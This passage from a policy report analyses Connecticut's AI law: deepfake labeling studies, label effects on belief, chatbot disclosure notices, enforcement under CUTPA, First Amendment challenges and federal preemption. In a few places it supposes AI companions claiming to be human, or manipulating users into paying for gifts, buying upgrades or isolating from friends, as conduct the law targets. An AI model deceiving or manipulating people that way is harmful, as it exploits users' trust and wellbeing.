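Of those 500, 400 came from searches on subjects like politics, conflict and disasters. The researchers judged that 43 of the 400 were deepfakes, meaning AI-made or manipulated images that could pass for real. Platforms had labeled only 14 of the 43, or 33%. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

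The most likely reason for the lower rate is that many real posts have no readable mark when they are uploaded. Someone may have taken a screenshot, downloaded the clip from another platform, or used a generator that adds no mark. The study can't separate these causes. Its sample of deepfakes is also small, and deepfakes are hard to identify by eye. Pairs of researchers agreed about 84% of the time on whether a post was a deepfake, and five posts they had not classed as AI-made had a platform's AI label.

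Some labels are also easy to miss. On Instagram, 60% of the AI labels in the full collection were visible on the post itself, and the rest appeared only in the description. On YouTube, 82% were visible on the post itself.

These results are discouraging for a rule like Connecticut's, which requires hidden data but no display. Perfect compliance with section 15 would help by giving platforms more marks to read, since they label many files when the marks are intact. But in September they missed almost four in ten test posts, most of which had readable marks when the researchers uploaded them. More marking by AI companies can't stop platforms from missing readable marks. California's duties for large platforms, which start in January 2027, could probably reduce these misses, and repeating the September test next spring would show by how much.

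### Whether a label changes what people believe

Labels make people doubt AI-generated pictures. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, a 2026 conference paper, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve Instagram-style posts. Six had real news photographs and six had AI-made or AI-altered images, mostly about politics. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Everyone said whether they thought the events in the pictures had really happened.

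Both labels lowered belief in the images that had them, by about 0.27 standard deviations on average. If answers follow a bell curve, that moves a typical answer from the 50th percentile to about the 39th. The effect is not large, and many people must still have believed labeled fakes.

The labels also made people slightly more likely to believe the pictures without labels. The researchers call this an implied authenticity effect, and it was about a fifth as large as the effect of the label itself. It is harmless or even useful when the unlabeled picture is real, as most were, but it also makes people more likely to believe fakes that the platform missed.

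In the August sample of posts about politics, conflict and disasters, platforms had labeled about one deepfake in three, leaving two unlabeled fakes for each labeled one. If each unlabeled fake gains a fifth of what the labeled one loses, the unlabeled fakes would cancel about 40% of the labels' benefit. On this rough calculation, partial labeling would still do more good than harm. However, the participants in the experiment were young, with an average age of 31, and they saw posts with blurred account names and no likes or comments, so the balance could be different on a real feed.

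In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. As intended, labeling the AI images made people less likely to believe false claims paired with them. But the labels also had the troubling side effect of making people more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims paired with labeled AI images.

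The first of these side effects matters because a false story can use a real picture. Someone can post a real photo of an old flood and claim it shows New Haven this morning. The photo correctly has no AI label, and a viewer who has learned to rely on labels may take that as a sign that the story is true. The second hurts honest users, such as a charity that illustrates an accurate warning about flood insurance with a generated picture. In both cases, people rely on labels to judge whether a story is true, when the labels only show how the picture was made.

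Experiments on text found a similar penalty. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered belief in them, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Participants tended to assume that the label meant AI had done all of the work, not that the headline was false.

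Later results have been less uniform. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar drop for an article shown to a representative sample of British adults, but only limited wider effects. It also notes that some earlier experiments found no significant effect on credibility, perhaps because they relied on volunteers. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes a study in which labels sometimes increased belief in misinformation and lowered trust in correct science. The increased belief in misinformation deserves less weight because it comes from a news report of a single study and conflicts with most other results on false content, while the loss of trust in accurate content has better support.

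### When people know that a video is fake

A convincing deepfake may still influence viewers who read a warning label before watching it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched a deepfake of someone who seemed to confess to a crime or a moral offense. Some were first warned that it was fake, but the video still influenced them.

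A related experiment used a deepfake of a witness accusing someone else of a crime. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports that giving viewers further reasons to distrust the witness didn't make the warning work better. So the problem is probably not just that the warnings were too weak.

Timing makes this worse for Connecticut. Participants in the confession experiments saw the warning before the video, but a resident who relies on hidden provenance data will usually check it only after watching. By then the false confession has already influenced them, and there is no reason to expect a later warning to work better than an early one.

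Hidden data on its own does not make people distrust true content or trust unlabeled fakes, because almost nobody sees it. Connecticut's approach therefore avoids these side effects of labels, but it also gives up most of their benefit. This will change if platforms start to display the data, either because of California's law or because Connecticut's legislature requires a signal that the state's working group has proposed.

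A neutral label is a sensible starting point for the group, since "AI-generated" reduced belief in fake pictures without implying that anyone meant to deceive. It would help to add that the label describes how the picture was made, not whether the post is true, although these studies didn't test that sentence. Young and colleagues recommend a standard mark that people everywhere would interpret the same way, and more research on how to display provenance before companies choose a design.

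Platforms may not choose prominent labels voluntarily. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which people engaged less with content that had an AI label. Platforms and many of the people who post on them earn money from engagement, so both have a reason to keep labels small.

### Whether knowing that a chatbot is AI protects people

A chatbot notice has a more limited purpose than a label on a news picture, because it only needs to tell people that they are talking to a machine. If a job applicant thinks a human recruiter is texting about a night shift, one clear sentence should correct that belief, and the applicant can then decide what to say. It is harder to say whether knowing this protects people from influence.

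The best available evidence suggests that labeling content as AI-generated does little to make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written messages about public policies. Telling readers that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive, regardless of their political party, age, education or previous experience with AI. The deepfake experiments point the same way, because people were affected by deepfakes even when they knew what they were looking at.

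The experiment tested single messages about policy, and reading one message is very different from talking to a companion every night for a year. It also can't show whether a customer would buy fewer boots from a chatbot like Emma after learning that it isn't a person. People may care more about who is talking when the speaker claims personal experience of a product. Still, the result is a reason not to expect too much from disclosure. A user who knows that a companion is AI could be just as easily persuaded to buy an upgrade or to stop seeing a friend.

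The notice still has a purpose, because people have a reasonable interest in knowing whether they are confiding in a person, even if knowing changes nothing a researcher can measure. But these findings are a reason to judge the notice as a rule about honesty and to look elsewhere in the Act for protection against harm, such as the requirement that operators detect signs of suicide and refer users to help.

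### Reminders every one or three hours

Repeating the notice is harder to justify than giving it once. The first notice can correct a false belief, but by the third, the user either already knows or isn't reading the notices. CCIA made this point when it compared hourly notices to cookie banners.

A reminder might also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose a lonely man talks to an AI companion until 1 a.m. because he has nobody else to talk to. He already knows it is AI, so a message at 12:50 gives him no new information, but it does remind him that nobody is there, possibly at the worst moment of his night. It could also worsen any shame he feels about relying on the companion. He might close the app and call someone, or he might just feel more alone.

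Reminders may still help. Someone who knows at the start of a conversation that a companion is AI can lose sight of it after hours of affectionate talk, especially if the companion talks about its feelings. An interruption might also prompt a tired teenager to go to bed, whatever the message says. And if a companion can comfort users only while they forget it is AI, leaving out the reminders won't fix that problem.

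The label experiments don't settle whether hourly reminders keep users safe or endanger them, because they measured short-term beliefs about pictures, videos and articles, not loneliness or attachment over months. For now, confident claims either way go beyond this evidence.

Connecticut's version reduces the possible harm. The man in the example would probably get no reminders from an app that is plainly sold as AI, and a permanent label would not interrupt him at a bad moment. The label's weakness is that people stop noticing things that are always on the screen.

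Connecticut's reminder requirement leaves out people who know that a companion is AI but depend on it anyway. They may be the users who need reminders most if reminders help them, but leaving them out protects them if reminders do harm.

Differences between state laws could help answer the question. New York requires reminders even when a companion is obviously artificial, so an operator could compare its users there with those in Connecticut on how long they talk, how often they come back and how often they show signs of crisis. The comparison would be imperfect because the two groups differ in other ways. An operator could get a more reliable answer by randomly assigning its Connecticut users to permanent labels or timed reminders, since the Act allows either.

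## 2025 to December 2026: enforcement, free-speech law and federal preemption

Only the Attorney General, William Tong, can enforce the Act's notice and provenance rules, although CUTPA, the 1973 consumer law they rely on, normally lets consumers sue too. Wiggin and Dana's *2026 Legislative Session* (2026) counts twelve Connecticut provisions that rely on CUTPA but that only the Attorney General can enforce, up from four before 2026. Most of the twelve are about technology.

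### What the Attorney General can obtain

Tong can ask the Superior Court to order a company to stop, to pay customers back or, in some cases, to accept a court-appointed receiver. The state does not have to prove that the company harmed the public, according to Counsel Stack's text of *Conn. Gen. Stat. § 42-110m* (2026). This matters most for provenance data, because it would be very hard to show that one picture's missing record hurt anybody.

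Refunds suit the subscription rule better than the rule on marking AI-generated content, because it is hard to see who would get a refund for an unmarked picture. If a company sold a plan without disclosing a limit of 300 images a month, the court could order refunds for customers who thought they were buying more.

The state can also recover a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each "wilful" violation. According to FindLaw's *Connecticut General Statutes § 42-110o*, a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the law. A large AI company could hardly claim ignorance of the provenance rule, but it would have a better defense where the Act is unclear, for example if it had counted an AI companion's opening notice as the notice for the first three hours.

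The Act does not specify how to count violations. The largest civil penalty ever under CUTPA was calculated by the day, at $5,000 for each of 621 days of violations plus $25,000 for each of 73 days on which the defendant violated a temporary injunction. Wiggin and Dana give the total as $4,930,000.

By the same method, the maker of a generator could owe up to $330,000 for leaving out provenance data from October 1 to December 5, 2026. If each picture counted as a separate violation, the penalty for 100,000 unmarked pictures could in theory reach $500 million, but $5,000 per violation is only a maximum, and a court would be very unlikely to go that far. For the largest AI companies, a penalty counted by the day would be small, so a court order to fix the product would probably matter more.

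Many cases may never reach a judge, because CUTPA lets the state's Commissioner of Consumer Protection accept an "assurance of voluntary compliance", an agreement that settles the case without the company admitting a violation. Since June 2025, an assurance can include a monetary settlement, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 735a Unfair Trade Practices* (2026). Breaking an assurance counts as a wilful violation, so a company that signs one gives up much of its chance to argue later that the rule was unclear.

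The commissioner can also demand documents and sworn answers, which would help in a case about AI companions. For example, the state could ask an operator how often it asked its companion "Are you real?" in testing and what the companion answered.

However, CUTPA gives these powers to the commissioner, while the Act's AI duties are enforced "solely" by the Attorney General. That probably rules out the commissioner's own hearings and penalties, but it is less clear whether the commissioner may investigate for Tong. A company might also argue that Tong can go to court only if the commissioner asks him to, because CUTPA describes such cases that way. The argument would do little to help the company, since the commissioner could make the request.

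Public Act 26-100 creates a pilot program, starting in October 2027, in which approved outside organizations will check AI models against safety standards. Companies cannot use the results as evidence in cases that the Attorney General or a state agency brings.

### Sixty days to fix a violation, but only for employment tools

For violations up to December 31, 2027, Section 12 of the Act lets Tong send an employer a notice of violation and give it 60 days to fix the problem before he sues, if he thinks the employer can fix it. The employment-notice rules cover tools deployed from October 1, 2027, so employers can use this cure period only for violations of those rules in the first three months.

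The employer has no right to this warning, because section 12 provides only that the Attorney General "may" give it. Some mistakes are also hard to cure. If a warehouse rejected an applicant without the written notice that section 10 requires before a decision, sending the notice afterwards would not be enough, and the warehouse might have to reopen the application and decide again.

The Act gives no similar period to makers of AI generators or operators of companions. Tong could sue over a picture made on October 1 without writing to the company first. He might well write first anyway, because a letter costs much less than a lawsuit and may get the product fixed sooner.

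### Private suits

The Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA) normally lets anyone who loses money or property because of an unfair or deceptive practice sue. Consumers can bring class actions, and a court can award punitive damages and attorneys' fees. Businesses often worry more about these suits than about the Attorney General, because a class action can combine thousands of small losses into one large case.

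Sections 5 and 15 rule out private lawsuits in three ways. They reserve enforcement "solely" to the Attorney General, state that CUTPA's section on private suits does not apply, and say that they provide no basis for a private right of action. The repealed section 1 had the same three sentences, and so does the subscription rule that replaced it.

| Rules | Attorney General only? | Private suits expressly excluded? | Cure period |
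|---|---|---|---|
| AI subscriptions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Companion notices and the ban on claiming to be human (section 5) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Companions and minors (section 6) | Yes | No | No |
| Automated employment tools (sections 8 to 11) | Yes | Yes | Possible for violations through 2027 |
| Provenance data (section 15) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Social media and minors (section 39) | No | No | No |

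A consumer may still have a case that doesn't depend on SB 5. The Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection explains that a practice can be unfair or deceptive even if the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA) does not explicitly prohibit it. Suppose a dating site charges a man $600 to exchange messages with "Jess", an AI companion. He could argue that the site deceived him into paying by pretending that Jess was a woman.

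The site would reply that the Act leaves this conduct to the Attorney General. The man probably has the better argument, because the exclusion covers violations of section 5, and he would be suing over a deception that cost him money, not over a missing notice. But he would have to prove the deception, whereas the Attorney General would only have to prove that section 5 required a notice and the site didn't give one.

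### The missing sentences in section 6

Section 6, on minors who use AI companions, also reserves enforcement "solely" to the Attorney General, but it leaves out the other two sentences. Lawyers disagree about whether the omission lets families sue. The answer affects the notice that mental health companions must show to minors, because section 6 requires it.

Davis Wright Tremaine contradicted itself in a May client alert about who can enforce the Act's rules on minors and companions. The firm wrote that the Act allows private suits over those rules, and later that the Attorney General has "exclusive authority" to enforce them. Wiggin and Dana lists section 6 among the provisions that only the Attorney General can enforce, and the Future of Privacy Forum also reads the companion rules as creating no private right of action.

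Legislators expressly excluded private suits in sections 5, 12 and 15 but not in section 6, so a court could infer that they left the exclusion out of section 6 on purpose and allow private suits under it. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research noticed the difference in April. It first described the Attorney General as the sole enforcer of all the companion provisions, but then ruled out private suits only for the duties in section 5. A parent could also point out that CUTPA's right to sue applies to unfair trade practices generally unless a law takes it away.

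The argument against private suits is simpler. If families can sue, the Attorney General is not the only enforcer, and "solely" means nothing. Legislators also knew how to leave private suits available, because they did so in section 39 by omitting "solely." On this view, the two extra sentences in section 5 are only a precaution, and their absence from section 6 was probably an oversight.

The second reading is more convincing because it gives "solely" its ordinary meaning. But the question is open enough that a company would be unwise to assume families can't sue. The legislature could easily have settled it in Public Act 26-100 but didn't change section 6.

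Even if a court allowed private suits, many families would have trouble bringing them because CUTPA requires a loss of money or property. The easiest case would involve an AI companion that told a 15-year-old to buy a $40 gift to keep their relationship going, which section 6 requires operators to take measures to prevent. A teenager who relied on a counseling app that never displayed the required statement might suffer much more harm without losing any money. The teenager's family might do better with an ordinary negligence claim, which doesn't depend on section 6.

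### The Attorney General's first guidance

Connecticut Attorney General Tong's September 16 advisory suggests that he cares most about children's chatbots and AI in employment, which may indicate where his lawyers will look first. The advisory doesn't mention provenance data, but section 15 still applies because an advisory can't change a statute. Tong also accused technology companies of recklessness and promised to protect residents "through legislation and litigation".

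The provenance rule would be one of the easiest for his office to check. An investigator could spend an afternoon making a few pictures with each popular generator and uploading them to public checking sites. The state could then send a letter about any file with no machine-readable mark, like the two that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in September, before the rule took effect.

Enforcing other parts of section 15 takes more technical knowledge. To decide whether a company should have added a watermark to its metadata, Tong's office would have to understand what watermarks cost and how well they survive. The Act may help a little, because it directs him to set up a technology fellowship with a nonprofit organization if money is available.

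Investigations could be under way even if no cases are public. CUTPA lets the commissioner withhold records of an investigation for up to 18 months, so the records of one that started in October 2026 could stay confidential until April 2028. The state can keep answers to its formal demands confidential for as long as the investigation lasts.

### When the government can require a disclosure

A company could argue that one of these duties violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Its chances of winning would depend mostly on which legal test the court applied.

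The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. A lawyer in Ohio had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court let the state require him to disclose this. It reasoned that a business has little interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services, so a state can require disclosure if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

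*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the *Zauderer* test. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was not about the clinics' own services and its subject was controversial. A second notice, which told patients that a clinic was unlicensed, failed even under *Zauderer*'s lenient test. California hadn't shown that patients were confused, and clinics might have to print the notice in as many as 13 languages in an advertisement.

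If *Zauderer* doesn't apply, the state has to show much more. For commercial speech, such as advertising, it usually needs evidence that the rule directly serves a substantial interest and doesn't go further than necessary. For fully protected speech, such as political argument or art, it normally needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and few laws pass that test.

### Provenance data: a mercury label or a milk label?

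Connecticut is in the Second Circuit, whose appeals court has ruled on two Vermont labeling requirements. In 1996 it blocked a label for milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because the state had offered little reason for it beyond consumer curiosity. In 2001 it allowed a label for lamps containing mercury, because the label served the public purpose of keeping mercury out of the environment. The second ruling also helped states by applying *Zauderer* to a label not meant to prevent deception.

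Connecticut would argue that provenance data are like the mercury label because they are facts about the company's own product. The state also has a better reason than curiosity for requiring them, because people have trouble telling AI-made pictures from real ones and some of those pictures are used to deceive. The burden is light, since the data can be invisible, a company can leave out trade secrets and users' identities, and it has to do only what is commercially and technically reasonable.

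A company would answer that providing a generated picture is different from selling an ordinary product. If a user asks an image generator for a cartoon of the governor, the cartoon is political speech, yet section 15 requires it to carry a factual disclosure chosen by the government, even if the user objects. *Zauderer* was about advertising, so a court could decide that its lenient test doesn't cover a disclosure attached to someone's art.

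In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of California's law against deceptive election deepfakes in 2024 and struck it down in 2025. The law required a label on parodies, and he blocked it in 2024 partly because the label had to be so large that it could fill the whole screen of the video in the case. The hidden data under Connecticut's SB 5 would not change how such a video looks, so the burden on the artist is far smaller.

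The lenient test is therefore the better fit for most of section 15, though a court might be less sure about a challenge from artists. Under a stricter test, the state would need to show that hidden data reduce deception. Hiding the data makes the rule easier to defend as a light burden, but it also makes the rule harder to defend as effective, because most viewers never check the data and platforms often ignore or remove them.

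### Companion and employment notices

The case for applying the lenient test to the companion notice is stronger. The notice tells users a simple fact about the service they are using, and the Act requires it only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the companion was human. *Zauderer* was about preventing that kind of mistake. The employment notice is similarly factual, and applicants have a practical reason to care that an automated system will help decide the outcome.

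A New York case supports this view. New York requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Retailers argued that the notice made an ordinary practice sound sinister, but in October 2025 a federal judge applied *Zauderer* and dismissed their challenge in *National Retail Federation v. James*. The judge reasoned that the notice was accurate and that customers' possible reaction to it did not make it controversial.

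The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts have blocked a Colorado law requiring social media warnings and a Virginia rule limiting minors' daily use. Colorado's law made platforms tell young users how social media affects their health, which researchers still dispute. The notice "You are communicating with an AI companion" is much easier to defend because nobody disputes it. The Colorado case would be a serious problem for Connecticut if the state had required companions to warn adults that AI friendship is bad for them.

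The repeated notices are the hardest part of the requirement to defend. An operator could argue that the first notice corrects any mistake, so interrupting a teenager seven more times in an evening is an undue burden, much as requiring notices in 13 languages was in *NIFLA*. The state could answer that the operator can avoid every interruption by displaying one permanent label. That option may be the main reason the requirement would survive.

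The ban on claiming to be human raises a different issue because it restricts a companion's output instead of requiring a notice. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so a company has no right to let its companion claim to be human to sell an upgrade. But fiction is fully protected, and a user who has asked the companion to play a Victorian detective isn't deceived by the line "I am a man of flesh and blood." An operator that challenged only the ban's application to such role-play would have a decent case.

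Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's words count as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. If other courts went further and ruled that it is not, operators would find the ban much harder to challenge. The notice would still be a message that the operator itself has to give, so how *Zauderer* applies would remain the main question for that requirement.

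### President Trump's order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to replace differing state AI laws with one national policy of light regulation. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission were to look for ways to override state rules with federal ones.

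The Justice Department formed its task force in January 2026. In April the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's 2024 AI act, which legislators replaced in May. The department objected to the act's rules on discrimination, not to its consumer notice requirement, so the case offers little guidance on Connecticut's notices.

Connecticut's legislators passed the Act less than five months after the order. International Business Times UK reported that they knew the administration opposed state AI laws. The order also did not stop California from rewriting its provenance law in September 2026.

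An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The Constitution makes federal laws supreme over state laws, but only Congress can pass federal laws. A president can direct federal officials but not Connecticut's Attorney General, who is a state official.

The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had instructed state courts to follow an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners, even where state procedural rules prevented it. The Court held that Texas did not have to obey, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president that power. An AI company that stopped adding provenance data because of Trump's order would also be wrong to assume that a president's order can override state law on its own.

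The order could still affect Connecticut indirectly. The Justice Department could ask a court to block the Act, but it would need a legal ground other than the order, such as the First Amendment. An agency could issue a rule that overrides state law, but only if Congress has given it that authority. No federal statute clearly gives either agency general power over AI. The legislature might also decide the Act isn't worth losing broadband money over, although that would be a political choice rather than a legal duty.

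The order's instructions to the Federal Trade Commission target state laws that force AI systems to change truthful output, so they seem a poor fit for Connecticut's rules. Provenance data add accurate information to a file, and the ban on claiming to be human stops AI systems from making a false statement.

### What Congress could change

Congress could override the Act, but it has been reluctant to displace state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of a ban tried again that autumn to pass one through the annual defense bill and failed. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a federal law that would displace burdensome state AI rules but keep state protections for children and general laws against fraud. In his September advisory, Tong still described "Trump's Washington" as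 "unable and unwilling to do this work".

If Congress passed such a law, its wording would decide which Connecticut duties survived. The rules on minors would have the best chance, while section 15 could be at risk because it applies only to AI. Connecticut might argue that section 15 is part of CUTPA, a general consumer law, but that argument is weak because section 15 creates a new duty and relies on CUTPA only for penalties. CUTPA's general ban on deception would probably remain, so Tong could still sue a dating site that passed off AI profiles as real people, even if he could no longer require a notice every three hours.

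Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an existing federal law, could matter sooner. It protects online platforms from many claims over what their users post. In August 2025 the judge in *Kohls* relied on it to strike down a second California law, which required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes. Section 230 is unlikely to help the makers of AI generators against section 15, because that rule covers what their own systems produce. But if Connecticut's working group proposes that social media platforms signal AI content, the platforms will probably cite this ruling. Connecticut could more easily defend requiring them to pass on data already in the file than requiring them to judge which posts are fake.
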